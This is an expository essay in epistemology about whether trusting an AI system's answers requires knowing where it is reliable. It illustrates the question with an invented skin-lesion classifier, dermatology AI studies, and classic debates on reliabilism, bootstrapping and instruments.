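# Whether trusting an AI system's judgements requires knowing where it is reliable

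## What does it mean to know where an AI system is reliable?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give diagnoses, translations, forecasts and legal advice to people who often cannot check the answers. These people mostly rely on the system's record of having been right often enough before. But a system with a good record can still fail on whole classes of cases. Philosophers who study knowledge, and the engineers and officials who deploy these systems, therefore face the same question of whether a good record is enough, or whether the user, or someone whose word the user relies on, must also have grounds for a belief about the conditions under which the answers are reliable.

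Take an invented classifier for skin lesions, a program that receives a photograph and returns "benign" or "malignant". It is right 95% of the time. Nine tenths of the patients resemble the people whose photographs its makers used to build it, and for them it is right 98% of the time. For the remaining tenth it is right 68% of the time. The figures fit together:

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95

Suppose a doctor knows nothing about a classifier except the 95% figure she read in a brochure. What is she entitled to believe when it returns an answer about her patient?

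If her patients come from the same population as the makers' figures, 95% confidence is defensible, in the sense that over a year she will be right about as often as she expects. But the classifier is right for 98% of typical patients and 68% of atypical ones, and she can't ask which kind this patient is because she doesn't know there are two kinds. Out of 1,000 patients, the classifier errs on 50, and 32 of those errors fall on the 100 atypical patients. The brochure figure would also fit a classifier that is right 95% of the time for everybody, or one that is always right for nine tenths of patients and right half the time for the rest. If she moves to a clinic where half the patients are atypical, the average drops to 83% (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.68), even though the classifier hasn't changed.

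Real systems show the same pattern. *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a model trained on 41,290 cases of skin disease. The model was counted as correct when its top three diagnoses included the leading diagnosis of a panel of dermatologists. It scored 82.6% on cases held back from the development data. On new cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco, it scored 73.6% with photographs taken by clinicians and 70.7% with photographs taken by patients. The drop seems to have come mainly from the mix of diseases rather than from the cameras. Infections were more common at the clinics, while inflammatory conditions such as acne and eczema were more common in the development data. When the researchers resampled the new cases to match the original mix, the scores rose to 83.6% for clinicians'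 photographs and 79.1% for patients' photographs.

So the cases a system gets wrong may not differ from the rest in ways a doctor would think to check. Rikhye and colleagues found no link between the model's errors and age, sex or skin type. A narrative review, *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, lists several studies of other systems that did find worse results on darker skin, including a test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images. Small numbers may explain part of the disagreement, since only 63 patients in the San Francisco data had a recorded skin type in the two darkest categories. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to the general problem of data containing subsets of cases that nobody has recognised. They measured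 performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, so the 30-point gap in the invented example is large but not implausible.

### Where the 95% comes from

A person who programs a classifier by hand writes rules, such as "flag any mole wider than six millimetres", and anyone who reads them can see what they cover and what they ignore. Nobody writes such rules for a learned model. Its makers collect examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) to reduce its mistakes on them, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result therefore comes with no written statement of its limits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies these models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to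 us, the model's developers".

The makers therefore have to find out by testing. They keep part of their data, called the held-out test set, out of training and count how often the finished model is right on it. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a model's score on the data used to choose it will usually overstate its reliability. For the same reason, the makers can properly use a test set only once. If they look at the score and then go back and pick a better model, they have used the test set to choose the model.

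A good test score supports a fairly exact claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions under which the error on a test set is a sound estimate of the error on new cases. The test cases must have played no part in building the model, they must be independent draws from one fixed population, and there must be enough of them. Under those conditions, a score of 95% on 1,000 test patients will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. But the score estimates an average over the whole population. A separate score for the hundred or so atypical patients among the thousand could easily be nine points off the true figure for their group, and somebody would first have to think of counting them separately.

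One also can't tell from the score which of several models one has. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, describes a known problem with deep learning, the method behind most current AI: training often produces many models that do equally well on the test data but behave very differently in use.

The estimate also stops being valid when the population changes. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained and tested on and the cases it is used on. The doctor's move to a new clinic is one example. The mix of patients changed, but the 98% and 68% figures for the two groups did not, so a doctor who knew those figures and the new mix could calculate the new average. Some other shifts make the figures for each group out of date as well. Grote and colleagues mention the virus behind COVID-19, which mutated until many of the early symptoms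 had lost their predictive value.

### The domain requirement

With this in hand the terms can be exact. The *reliability* of a system over a set of cases D is the probability that it answers correctly, given that the case lies in D:

reliability over D = P(correct answer | case lies in D)

The classifier's reliability is 95% over all patients, 98% over the typical ones and 68% over the rest. A *competence domain* is the set of conditions under which a system is reliable enough for a given use. If the use requires 97% reliability, the classifier's domain can include the typical patients but not all patients, whereas if 60% is enough, it can include everyone.

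A *specification* is a description of the competence domain that someone can state, test and apply to a new case. "Adults with a single lesion on the trunk, photographed in the clinic" could serve as one. "Patients who resemble the training data" is a start, but a doctor cannot use it until somebody says in which respects they must resemble it. The classifier is perfectly reliable for "the patients whom the classifier diagnoses correctly", but that description is useless as a specification because a doctor would already need the diagnosis to apply it.

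*Warrant* is whatever makes it proper to believe an answer when the aim is truth, rather than convenience or politeness. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), on advice from large language models (the technology behind chatbots), treats warrant as a property of a recommendation, whichever model the evidence for it comes from. In the doctor's case, warrant is instead a property of her belief in the classifier's answer.

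The *domain requirement* is then the thesis that an answer is warranted only if someone is in a position to justifiably believe, for some specified D, both of these:

- the system is reliable enough in D;
- the present case lies in D.

A person is in a position to justifiably believe something when they have good enough evidence for it, whether or not they have drawn the conclusion. They may have good enough evidence that a system is reliable for a certain kind of case but not that the present case is of that kind, or the reverse. A hospital may have excellent figures on the system's reliability for adults but receive a photograph that doesn't give the patient's age. Or a doctor may know everything relevant about her patient but have no figures for patients of that kind.

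Duede comes close to this thesis. He argues that scientists are not in a position to establish "the conditions and limits" of justified belief in a deep learning model's reliability, because nobody can see how the model gets from input to output. He still thinks they can be justified in relying on such models, on grounds that philosophy has yet to describe properly. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) requires sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing checks on reliability, and some way for users to notice *defeaters*, which are reasons that take away the warrant a belief would otherwise have. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue that the system itself should help users see when an output falls outside its reliable scope.

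The domain requirement is easy to confuse with a weaker one, that someone justifiably believe the system to be generally reliable. The doctor with the brochure may well meet the weaker requirement, and she may also meet the domain requirement. "Patients like those in the makers' test" specifies a range of cases, 95% may be enough for her purpose, and she may have good reason to think that her patient belongs in that range. If the range can be this coarse, the domain requirement adds only that the patient must come from the tested population, which still rules out the doctor who has moved clinics without checking. The requirement becomes much stricter if D may not contain a group for which reliability is 68%, and how finely to choose the range of cases is a separate dispute.

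Knowing where a system is reliable is different from understanding how it works. A hospital could learn where the classifier is reliable by testing it on thousands of patients of every kind, without examining how it works. Understanding can help, though. Grote and colleagues retell the case of a model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the pictures. Anyone who knows this can predict that the model will have trouble with a wolf on grass. But a person may also understand how a system works without knowing where it is reliable.

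Lacking knowledge of the mechanism is called *epistemic opacity*. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque if, given the person's nature, knowing them all is impossible. A process may therefore be opaque to the doctor and less so to the engineer. A process can also be opaque when nothing is hidden. As Duede notes, people can inspect every weight in a deep learning model but cannot interpret the weights in terms of the thing the model is about. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans have difficulty knowing and understanding why its outcomes arise. On either account,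 opacity prevents people from deriving a specification from the mechanism. They can still test the system, but whether testing can ever be enough is disputed.

### How versions of the requirement differ

People who seem to disagree about the domain requirement are sometimes talking about different theses. There are four places where they can part ways.

The "someone" in the definition who must know where the system is reliable could be the doctor, her hospital, the developer or a regulator. The requirement is much easier to meet if only a regulator must know than if every doctor must. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, distinguish developers, end-users, certifiers and the public, and argue that most users will have to rely on certification. They also describe a rescue robot whose screen reads "door, 100%". A novice may be certain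 there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limitations is likely to be more careful, so the same display can lead one person to form beliefs reliably and another to form them unreliably.

Versions also differ in how strong the attitude must be. One could require that somebody know the specification is true. A weaker version could require only justified belief, or evidence that would support such a belief if anyone formed it. An even weaker version could require only that nobody have a reason to doubt that the case is normal. The doctor with the brochure easily meets this last requirement because she knows too little to have such a reason.

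The specification can also vary in detail, from "patients at clinics like this one" to a list of diseases, ages and cameras with a success rate for each. A more detailed specification needs more test data. If 1,000 test patients are spread evenly over 50 kinds of case, each kind has only 20 patients, which is too few to tell 98% from 85% with any confidence. Someone who demands both a detailed specification and strong evidence for every line of it may be asking for more data than any hospital has.

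The last difference is whether the question concerns knowledge, justified belief or responsible action. Suppose the classifier is reliable for patients like this one, but nobody can show it. Externalists, who hold that facts beyond the believer's reach can justify a belief, may say that the doctor knows the lesion is benign. Internalists, who hold that a justification must be accessible to the believer on reflection, will deny it. Even an externalist could think it reckless of her to cancel the biopsy. Schmidt and Blatt draw a similar distinction, writing that the mere fact that a process is reliable may be enough to credit someone with knowledge, but that people who must act on a result and answer for it need reasons they can give. They also think that the reliability required depends on the moral stakes. A classifier that is right 95% of the time might be reliable enough to set the order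 in which a dermatologist sees patients, but not to rule out appointments for some of them.

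## Can a source give knowledge to someone who does not know that it is reliable?

Whether the doctor can learn anything from a classifier she cannot vouch for is a special case of a question that philosophers have mostly discussed with humbler examples, such as eyesight, memory and a petrol gauge. Much of the recent argument concerns a principle that Stewart Cohen stated in 2002 and called KR:

KR: a source K can give a person S knowledge only if S knows that K is reliable.

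A source here is anything a person gets beliefs from. If KR is true, a traveller who reads the time off a station clock with no idea whether it is reliable doesn't come to know the time, even if the clock has never been wrong. Many epistemologists reject KR, and *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* counts Alston, Goldman, Nozick and Sosa among them. But rejecting KR has consequences that few of them want to accept, and so does accepting it.

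### Sellars, Norman and Truetemp

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars asked what makes the remark "This is green" an expression of knowledge. Suppose that training has given Jones a tendency to say it when, and only when, he is looking at something green in standard conditions. His remarks are then good evidence of green objects, much as a thermometer's reading is good evidence of the temperature. Sellars thought that knowledge also requires Jones to recognise the remark's authority, meaning that one can infer from it that something green is there. Jones must be able to draw this inference himself, which requires the concepts of green, of saying "This is green" and of standard conditions for seeing colours. On his view, then, Jones must know that his saying "This is green" in those conditions is a reliable sign of something green.

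This rests on Sellars's view of what knowledge is. He holds that when we call a state of Jones's knowledge, we are placing it in "the logical space of reasons", among the things that a person can justify, rather than describing it. A thermometer's readings don't belong there, because a thermometer can't justify anything.

The view seems to start a regress. Jones can only know that his reports are reliable from past cases in which he said "green" and the thing was green. If he knew at the time that those things were green, he must already have known that his reports were reliable, and the same problem arises for each earlier case. Sellars replied that Jones needn't have known at the time that the things were green. He has to remember now that they were green and that he called them green. When he said "green" as a two-year-old, he was only showing a habit that adults had taught him. This deals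 with the regress into the past, but Jones still depends on his memory, and presumably he would have to know that it is reliable too. Sellars accepted some mutual dependence of this kind. Observation reports support general facts about what is a sign of what, and those facts support the reports. He thought empirical knowledge was rational because people can question any part of it, though not all of it at once.

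Laurence BonJour argued for a similar requirement in 1980 using an invented case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) retells. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and his power produced it, but no image or feeling comes with it. BonJour held that Norman isn't justified in believing it because, as far as Norman can tell, it could be a stray thought.

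Keith Lehrer's version, from *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), uses a device instead of a mysterious power. A surgeon has secretly implanted a tiny thermometer in the head of a Mr Truetemp, together with a device that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp therefore keeps having accurate thoughts about the temperature. He is slightly puzzled by this, but he accepts the thoughts without ever checking a thermometer. Lehrer denied that Truetemp knows the temperature, because Truetemp has no idea that his thoughts about it are correct.

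Most people who hear these stories feel that something is missing, but that feeling doesn't by itself show that the missing thing is knowledge of reliability. An ordinary adult who woke up with a conviction about where the President was would have good reason to distrust it, and it is hard to set that reason aside when judging Norman, whatever BonJour stipulates. So the cases might show only that people must not ignore reasons for doubt, which is a much weaker claim than KR.

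### Why reliability might be enough

Alvin Goldman offered the best-known alternative in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He noticed that the ways of forming beliefs that people regard as bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, mostly produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. His *process reliabilism* makes this the explanation. A belief that comes straight from a reliable process, such as seeing, is justified. A belief that someone infers from other beliefs is justified if those beliefs are, and if the inference is of a kind that usually leads from truths to truths. Goldman left the required share of truths vague, though it must be well above one half and may be less than one. (It also matters how broadly one describes the process, which philosophers call the generality problem.)

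On this view, a belief's history affects whether it is justified, even if the believer does not know that history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Arthur, who has good grounds for two beliefs that together imply a third, but holds the third only because he would like it to be true. He is not justified in holding it, even though he could have inferred it from the other two.

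Process reliabilism can easily explain how children and animals have knowledge. A three-year-old who sees the dog on the sofa seems to know that it is there. She has no concept of reliability, let alone of standard conditions of perception, so KR implies that she doesn't know it. Sellars was prepared to accept this. He described a learner's early reports as only "superficially like" the later ones that express knowledge. Most externalists consider this implication a serious problem for KR.

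Reliabilists still have to explain the case of Norman, the clairvoyant. Goldman later replied that people keep mental lists of approved and disapproved ways of forming beliefs, and that clairvoyance resembles things on the disapproved list. This may well explain why people judge Norman as they do, but it doesn't settle whether they are right. Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a belief not based on inference must come from a "primal system", a capacity that develops through learning and inborn constraints and whose workings the person can't observe by introspection. Eyesight is such a system, but the device a surgeon implanted in Truetemp is not. If Lyons is right, the problem with Truetemp's thoughts is where they come from, and it wouldn't be fixed by his knowing that they were accurate.

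Internalists' second objection is that reliability doesn't seem necessary for justification either. If a demon deceived people about everything around them while giving them experiences exactly like ours, their perception would be thoroughly unreliable. Yet they would reason from the same appearances as we do, and it seems harsh to say that we are justified and they are not. Some externalists accept that verdict and say that the victims have less evidence than we do, because they know less.

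William Alston thought that much of the support for demands like KR came from confusing the state of being justified with the act of showing that one is justified. People usually do the latter when challenged, and it does require reasons for trusting one's sources. A witness may recognise her neighbour in the street but be unable to explain to a barrister how she tells him from his brother. It doesn't follow that she wasn't justified in believing that she saw him. Sellars does seem to treat the two as the same when he speaks of "justifying and being able to justify what one says". He would have denied that this was a mistake, because he thought that being able to give reasons is part of knowing. Alston's distinction therefore puts the burden of argument on anyone who defends the demand, but it doesn't refute the demand.

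The demand also threatens to leave people with no knowledge at all. If someone must know that her eyes are reliable before she can learn anything from them, she has to find that out from another source, such as touch, and she must first know that touch is reliable too. She can't have infinitely many sources, so she eventually comes back to one she has already used. In *Frictional coherentism?*, Wright (2011) says more generally that "it isn't a great idea" to make getting one warrant depend on first getting another.

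Michael Bergmann's *Justification without Awareness* (2006) poses a dilemma for internalists who say that a belief is justified only if the believer is aware of whatever justifies it. Suppose that Norman's clairvoyant beliefs come with a tingle, and that he is aware of the tingle. If awareness alone is enough, his beliefs now meet the requirement. But he has no idea that the tingle has anything to do with truth, so from his own point of view his beliefs are as accidental as they were before. Suppose instead that he must also take the tingle to be a sign of truth. He must then be justified in taking it that way, which requires him to be aware of something that justifies this further belief, and to take that as a sign of truth in turn. The regress never ends, and the beliefs it requires become more complicated at each stage. Bergmann concluded that an awareness requirement either fails to answer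 the complaint that motivated it or rules out justified belief altogether.

### The driver who checks her gauge by reading it

All this seems to be a reason to give up KR, but doing so creates a problem, which Jonathan Vogel illustrated with a story in 2000. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets out the story in detail. Roxanne drives a car with a highly reliable petrol gauge. She has never checked whether it is reliable and has no reason to think that it is or that it isn't, but she believes what it reads. One day she decides to find out whether the gauge is reliable, and proceeds as follows.

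1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. She believes, because the gauge reads "full", that the tank is full.
3. She puts the two together: the gauge reads "full" and the tank is full, so the gauge is right this time.
4. She does the same on many other days, with the gauge at various levels, and notes each time that it was right.
5. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Nobody thinks that Roxanne has learned anything about her gauge. But a reliabilist seems unable to reject any step of her reasoning. Her belief about the reading is justified because her eyesight is reliable, and her belief about the tank is justified because the gauge is reliable. Combining two justified beliefs is legitimate, and so is generalising from a large and varied set of cases. Vogel concluded that reliabilism must be false because it permits this procedure, which he called *bootstrapping*.

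Suppose she had instead checked the gauge against an accurate dipstick on ten separate days. A gauge that is right 95% of the time would agree with the dipstick on all ten days with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. For a gauge that is right half the time, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Ten agreements would therefore be strong evidence, because they are about 600 times as likely with the good gauge as with the bad one. Her actual method gives a score of ten out of ten with any gauge, even one stuck at "full", so the score favours neither.

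Cohen pointed out that the difficulty extends beyond reliabilism. On any theory that allows a source to give someone knowledge before she knows that it is reliable, she can accumulate such knowledge and infer from it that the source is reliable. He called this the problem of easy knowledge. It also arises for the view that justification is a matter of having good evidence, unless that view adds that one must know the evidence to be a reliable guide.

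One reading is enough to cause trouble because, as Wright notes, Roxanne could stop at step 3 and claim to know that the gauge was accurate this morning, which is already more than she is entitled to. His other examples come from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Someone looks at a red wall and knows that it is red. It seems she can then infer, without checking the lighting, that it is not a white wall under red lights. A visitor to the zoo can rule out in the same way that the zebras are painted mules.

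Alston had seen the problem before Vogel's story appeared. He thought that a person could in principle become justified in believing that perception is reliable by using perception to check it, provided that it is reliable. He admitted that crystal-ball gazing, if reliable, could be shown to be reliable from its own record in the same way. He wrote that this offers "a stone instead of bread" to someone who wants to know which sources to trust.

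### Ways out

Someone who rejects KR can try to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning without bringing the principle back. Wright suggests that evidence supports a hypothesis only if the person would be able to notice if the evidence were bad. If the gauge had been wrong on Tuesday, Roxanne would still have recorded another success. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, calls this feature "no-lose", because Roxanne's inquiry could support the gauge but never count against it. Wright adds that the small risks of error that accumulate over many readings are not the problem, because they also accumulate in a proper test with a dipstick.

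This diagnosis seems right, but Wright doubts that a strict reliabilist can use it. The diagnosis depends on how things would look to Roxanne if the gauge were wrong, and the strict reliabilist holds that how things look to the believer is irrelevant.

Dretske and Robert Nozick proposed a similar condition on knowledge: a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Roxanne fails this condition, because she would have believed her gauge was reliable even if it had not been. How clearly she fails depends on the kind of error the gauge would have made. Goldman remarked that randomly unreliable eyesight would produce masses of inconsistent beliefs, and a gauge that jumped from full to empty and back within the hour would likewise make Roxanne suspicious. But an unreliable gauge might just as easily read a quarter too high every day, which would produce no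 such inconsistency. People who accept the condition usually have to deny that we always know what we can see follows from what we know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Vogel's objection that the condition rules out some ordinary knowledge by induction.

Other philosophers are more tolerant of circular arguments. Peter Markie, in *Easy knowledge* (2005), and James Pryor think the fault in such arguments is that they can't persuade someone who already doubts the source. If Roxanne's husband suspects the gauge, its readings won't reassure him. Bergmann adds that once Roxanne herself has a reason to suspect the gauge, its readings won't restore her justification either. Both points are true, but in Vogel's story nobody suspects the gauge. Roxanne just doesn't know whether it is reliable, and her reasoning still seems worthless.

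Those who keep KR must explain how a person could come to know that her most basic sources are reliable. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that we know this directly, by common sense. But if a guru's followers can't establish his reliability by checking his sayings against his own word, they will hardly do better by taking his word for it at the outset. Coherentists, who think that beliefs are justified by fitting together, point out that KR doesn't require either piece of knowledge to come first. A person might come to know about the wall and about the reliability of her eyesight at the same time, once her beliefs fit together well enough. James Van Cleve replied that she could get there by exactly the steps that Roxanne took, except that she would gain the knowledge only at the end. Blocking bootstrapping therefore requires knowledge of reliability to come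 first, and that version of KR leads to scepticism.

Wright proposes weakening the principle so that a source can give someone knowledge only if she either knows *or may rationally trust* that it is reliable. He argues that every inquiry takes some things for granted, and that trying to check them all would mean taking still more for granted. A person is therefore entitled to trust some of them without evidence. Since she must have this trust from the beginning, she can't justify it afterwards by reading the gauge.

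Critics such as Duncan Pritchard have replied that this shows at most that it is practical to trust our senses. Wright says that entitlement has no direct connection with likelihood of truth. Such an entitlement may be tolerable for eyesight or memory, where we have nothing better, but it is much less attractive for a petrol gauge, which Roxanne could check in five minutes. The regress is a problem for people who must vouch for all their sources at once. Someone who only has to vouch for a gauge can use her eyes and a dipstick, without first showing that her eyes are reliable. So KR might be quite reasonable as a principle about instruments even if it is hopeless as a principle about every source.

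### Sosa's two kinds of knowledge

Ernest Sosa has tried for several decades to keep what is right on both sides by distinguishing *animal knowledge*, which is true belief that comes from a competence, from *reflective knowledge*, which also requires a grasp of that competence. The child who sees the dog on the sofa has at least animal knowledge. So does a person with blindsight, who can give correct answers about objects that he isn't aware of seeing. Sosa (2015) says in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action* that if such a person doesn't know he has this ability, his beliefs fall short in one way, even though they are animal knowledge.

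Sosa says the person has to grasp three things, which he calls skill, shape and situation. An eyewitness needs good eyes (skill), must have been sober and awake (shape), and must have had adequate light and been close enough to the man she saw (situation). Sosa says that only an assessment of all three can properly determine whether someone is likely enough to be right, and so whether to answer or to suspend judgement. The assessment may be quick and even subconscious.

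He doesn't always ask for this. People ordinarily trust their memories and one another without reflection, and he calls that trust "appropriately blind". He thinks matters are different in a courtroom, a laboratory or a doctor's office, where people have to weigh all the reasons they have. There, a belief from a reliable source is not good enough if the believer can no longer say how reliable the source was.

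In *Judgment and Agency* (2015), Sosa considers a basketball player who shoots from near the limit of her range. She may score through skill without being able to tell whether she was close enough to shoot reliably. She can take credit for scoring, but she had no good basis for choosing to shoot. A review of his *Knowing Full Well* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes his general formula, on which a performance is "fully apt" only if its success derives sufficiently from the agent's assessment of her chances.

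The distinction may not solve Cohen's problem. Cohen and Van Cleve both object that Roxanne's method could give her animal knowledge that her gauge is reliable, which could then become part of the coherent picture that turns animal knowledge into reflective knowledge. Wright raises the opposite worry, asking how anyone could acquire reflective knowledge at all if she must first have it about everything it presupposes. Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflective knowledge deserves to rank above animal knowledge, because he finds little evidence that people who reflect on their beliefs become more reliable.

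Sosa's *Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial* (2006) explains what we learn from instruments and from other people in the same way, by the reliability of what they deliver. On his account, an instrument that is reliable about a field of propositions must not easily deliver a falsehood in that field, given how it is built and where it is placed. For example, a petrol gauge that works and is properly connected is reliable about the level of petrol in its own tank, but not about the level of oil.

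Sosa also seems to allow that some sources can't produce even animal knowledge without help. Lyons, who welcomes the idea, notes that Sosa separates sources whose deliverances can stand on their own from sources whose deliverances need reflective endorsement "to have any positive epistemic standing". If a gauge is the second kind of source, Roxanne never knew that her tank was full, so she can't use the gauge's readings to build its track record. Unlike Roxanne, real drivers know that carmakers fit gauges that work, and most have at some point filled up when the gauge showed empty and checked the needle against the pump.

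### From "reliable" to "reliable here"

In most of these stories, the source is simply reliable or unreliable. Norman's clairvoyance is perfect. Roxanne's gauge is accurate every day she looks at it, and the only question is whether she is entitled to say so. KR likewise concerns whether K is reliable, without specifying for what or when.

Suppose Roxanne now checks the gauge against a dipstick on twenty mornings, always on the level ground outside her house, and it is right every time. She has good grounds for calling it reliable, so KR no longer rules out her knowing the fuel level from it. Then she parks on a steep hill, where the fuel runs to one end of the tank and the gauge reads half full when only a quarter is left. She could easily have parked on a different hill, where the error happened to cancel out and the reading was correct. KR gives no reason to deny that she would have known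 the fuel level there, but the domain requirement does if she has evidence of the gauge's reliability only on level ground.

Some of the arguments come closer to the question of where a source is reliable. The person looking at the red wall needs the lighting to be normal, and the puzzle is how she can be warranted in assuming that it is. Sellars's observer has to know about standard conditions, which Sellars illustrates with John, a young necktie seller who has only ever seen colours by daylight. When electric light comes to his shop, John calls a tie green, and a friend takes it outside and shows him that it is blue. John has an excellent eye for colour, but he doesn't know that it fails under the new lamps.

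Anyone who argues from examples like John's to the domain requirement must add that the source is uneven in a way that matters, since a source that is equally good everywhere has everything as its domain. They must also say why ignorance of the unevenness removes warrant, when it might only call for lower confidence. If Roxanne knew her gauge's average reliability over all the places where she parks, including hills, she could match her confidence to it, as the doctor can with the figure in her brochure. A defender of the domain requirement must explain what is wrong with that. The cases of Norman and Truetemp don't help, because both men lack even the average.

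Meeting the requirement also takes a description that someone can state and test, which Sosa's assessment of skill, shape and situation need not involve. A basketball player can have a good sense of her range without being able to state it in metres. After his embarrassment, John might get into the habit of carrying ties to the door whenever the lamps are on. He would make fewer mistakes, but he might still be unable to say which lamps distort which colours. Anyone who demands such a description has to show why a habit like his would not be enough.

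## Can an AI system be trusted on the same grounds as an instrument, an expert or a drug?

People rely on many things whose workings they can't follow. A nurse reads a thermometer, a physicist uses a theorem whose proof is beyond her, and a patient takes a pill that no pharmacologist fully understands. If the justification for relying on one of these also applied to AI, the doctor with the skin classifier would know what she has to find out before relying on it. Duede argued in 2022 that the grounds for trusting instruments and experts don't apply to deep learning. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should treat AI much as it treats drugs, which doctors often prescribe without knowing why they work.

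### Why Duede thinks deep learning is a new case

Duede writes about scientists who take a model's output as a claim about the world and can't check it another way. (If a chemist can make the molecule a model suggests and see whether it works, it hardly matters how the model arrived at it.) He assumes such scientists can be justified in relying on a model, and asks what justifies them.

The most obvious ground for trusting an AI system is its past success. The success of deep learning in general is not enough, because nobody has counted the failed attempts, and other models' failures are weak evidence about this one anyway. The model's own test score is better evidence, but models with equal scores can behave differently in use, and because the models are opaque, scientists can't pick out the good ones by inspecting them. Duede adds that many real quantities have *fat tails*, meaning that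 extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. About one value in 3.5 million lies more than five units above the centre of a standard bell curve, compared with about one in 16 for the standard Cauchy curve, which has fat tails. A large test set may therefore contain many unusual cases and still be a poor guide to future ones.

Scientists trust instruments on other grounds. People can be justified in trusting a device they don't understand, as long as they have good reason to think that a stable physical process connects it to what it measures. In a Geiger counter, for example, a particle of radiation knocks an electron loose from a gas. If the voltage across the gas is high enough, that electron will knock more loose, and the avalanche produces a charge that the device can measure. Alchemists used litmus to detect acids centuries before anyone knew about pH, and Galileo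 kept improving his telescope when nobody could properly explain refraction. Once users have found the limits within which an instrument works, from theory or by experiment, they can rely on the physical process within those limits.

Duede denies that a deep learning model is an instrument of this kind. A computer is a physical device, but the model's reliability depends on the mathematical function the computer calculates, which someone with enough time could calculate with pen and paper.

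This makes the model look more like a simulation. Astronomers can't solve the equations for a cluster of stars exactly, so they use a computer to approximate the solution in small steps, far too many for anyone to check. They can still trust the result because they know the equations, why the approximation works, and for which kinds of equation it works. The engineers who build a deep learning model also know its arithmetic, in which each layer computes weighted sums and passes them on. But they don't know what principles the learned weights implement, or under what conditions those principles hold.

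We trust experts on different grounds. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but she knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. Duede thinks she can rely on this only because someone has evaluated the proof itself. He quotes the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote that the chain of appeals to authority "must end somewhere", with a person who has the evidence. Even if a deep learning model has reasons for its answers, Duede thinks nobody can evaluate them.

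Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification. He expects it to come from techniques that experiment on the model, for instance by changing its inputs and observing how the outputs respond. He calls these techniques promising but not yet robust, which makes it hard to see what justified the scientists who were already relying on models in 2022. He says it would be too pessimistic to deny that they were justified, given the breakthroughs deep learning had made possible. But this appeals to past success, which he had already rejected as a justification. He could reply that scientists had independently confirmed many of the breakthroughs, but by his own account opacity doesn't matter in those cases.

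### Can experiments find a model's limits?

People could find the limits of litmus by trying it out. Duede relies on the difference between a physical process and a mathematical function to explain why they can't do the same with a model, but that difference doesn't seem to justify treating the two cases differently. A finished model with fixed weights and no random element gives the same answer to the same photograph every time. The world also affects that answer, because light from the lesion enters the camera and determines the pixels. A digital thermometer likewise applies a formula to the signal from its sensor, and people don't trust it any less for that reason.

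How much a test reveals about untested cases matters more. Someone who checks a thermometer every five degrees from 0 to 100 needs 21 readings, and can be confident about the temperatures in between because mercury expands smoothly. Photographs of lesions can differ in many ways at once. Even 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the flash was on or whether hair covers the skin, produce 2²⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576, and the tester may have left out the condition that matters. Experiments can still find some of a model's limits, but they rely on assumptions about which differences are unimportant, and physics supplies those assumptions for a thermometer.

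Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, draws a similar distinction. A traditional instrument has a fixed measurement function based on physics, and its makers can calibrate it against known standards. A learned instrument gets its function from training data, so calibration may only establish how it behaves on a particular kind of data. This supports Duede's conclusion without requiring a sharp divide between physical and mathematical devices.

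Galileo could check what his telescope showed of a distant tower by walking to it, but he couldn't check what it showed of the Moon that way. Daily Philosophy's *Happy Birthday, Galileo's Telescope* recounts the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's objection that nobody had established that the telescope worked on the sky as it did on terrestrial objects. In machine-learning terms, Galileo had tested it on one distribution and was using it on another. Other astronomers could have helped by making their own observations, but the historian Stillman Drake, whom *Replication or Monopoly* discusses, noted that good telescopes were hard to get in 1610.

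Historians also disagree about whether Galileo worked without a theory. Some think he used trial and error, while others argue that he could hardly have reached a magnification of 30 that way and must have reasoned from what he knew about mirrors. So the telescope is good evidence that people can find an instrument's limits by experiment when they have something to compare it with, but poor evidence that they can do so otherwise. The same applies to the skin classifier, which a hospital can test on patients who have had biopsies.

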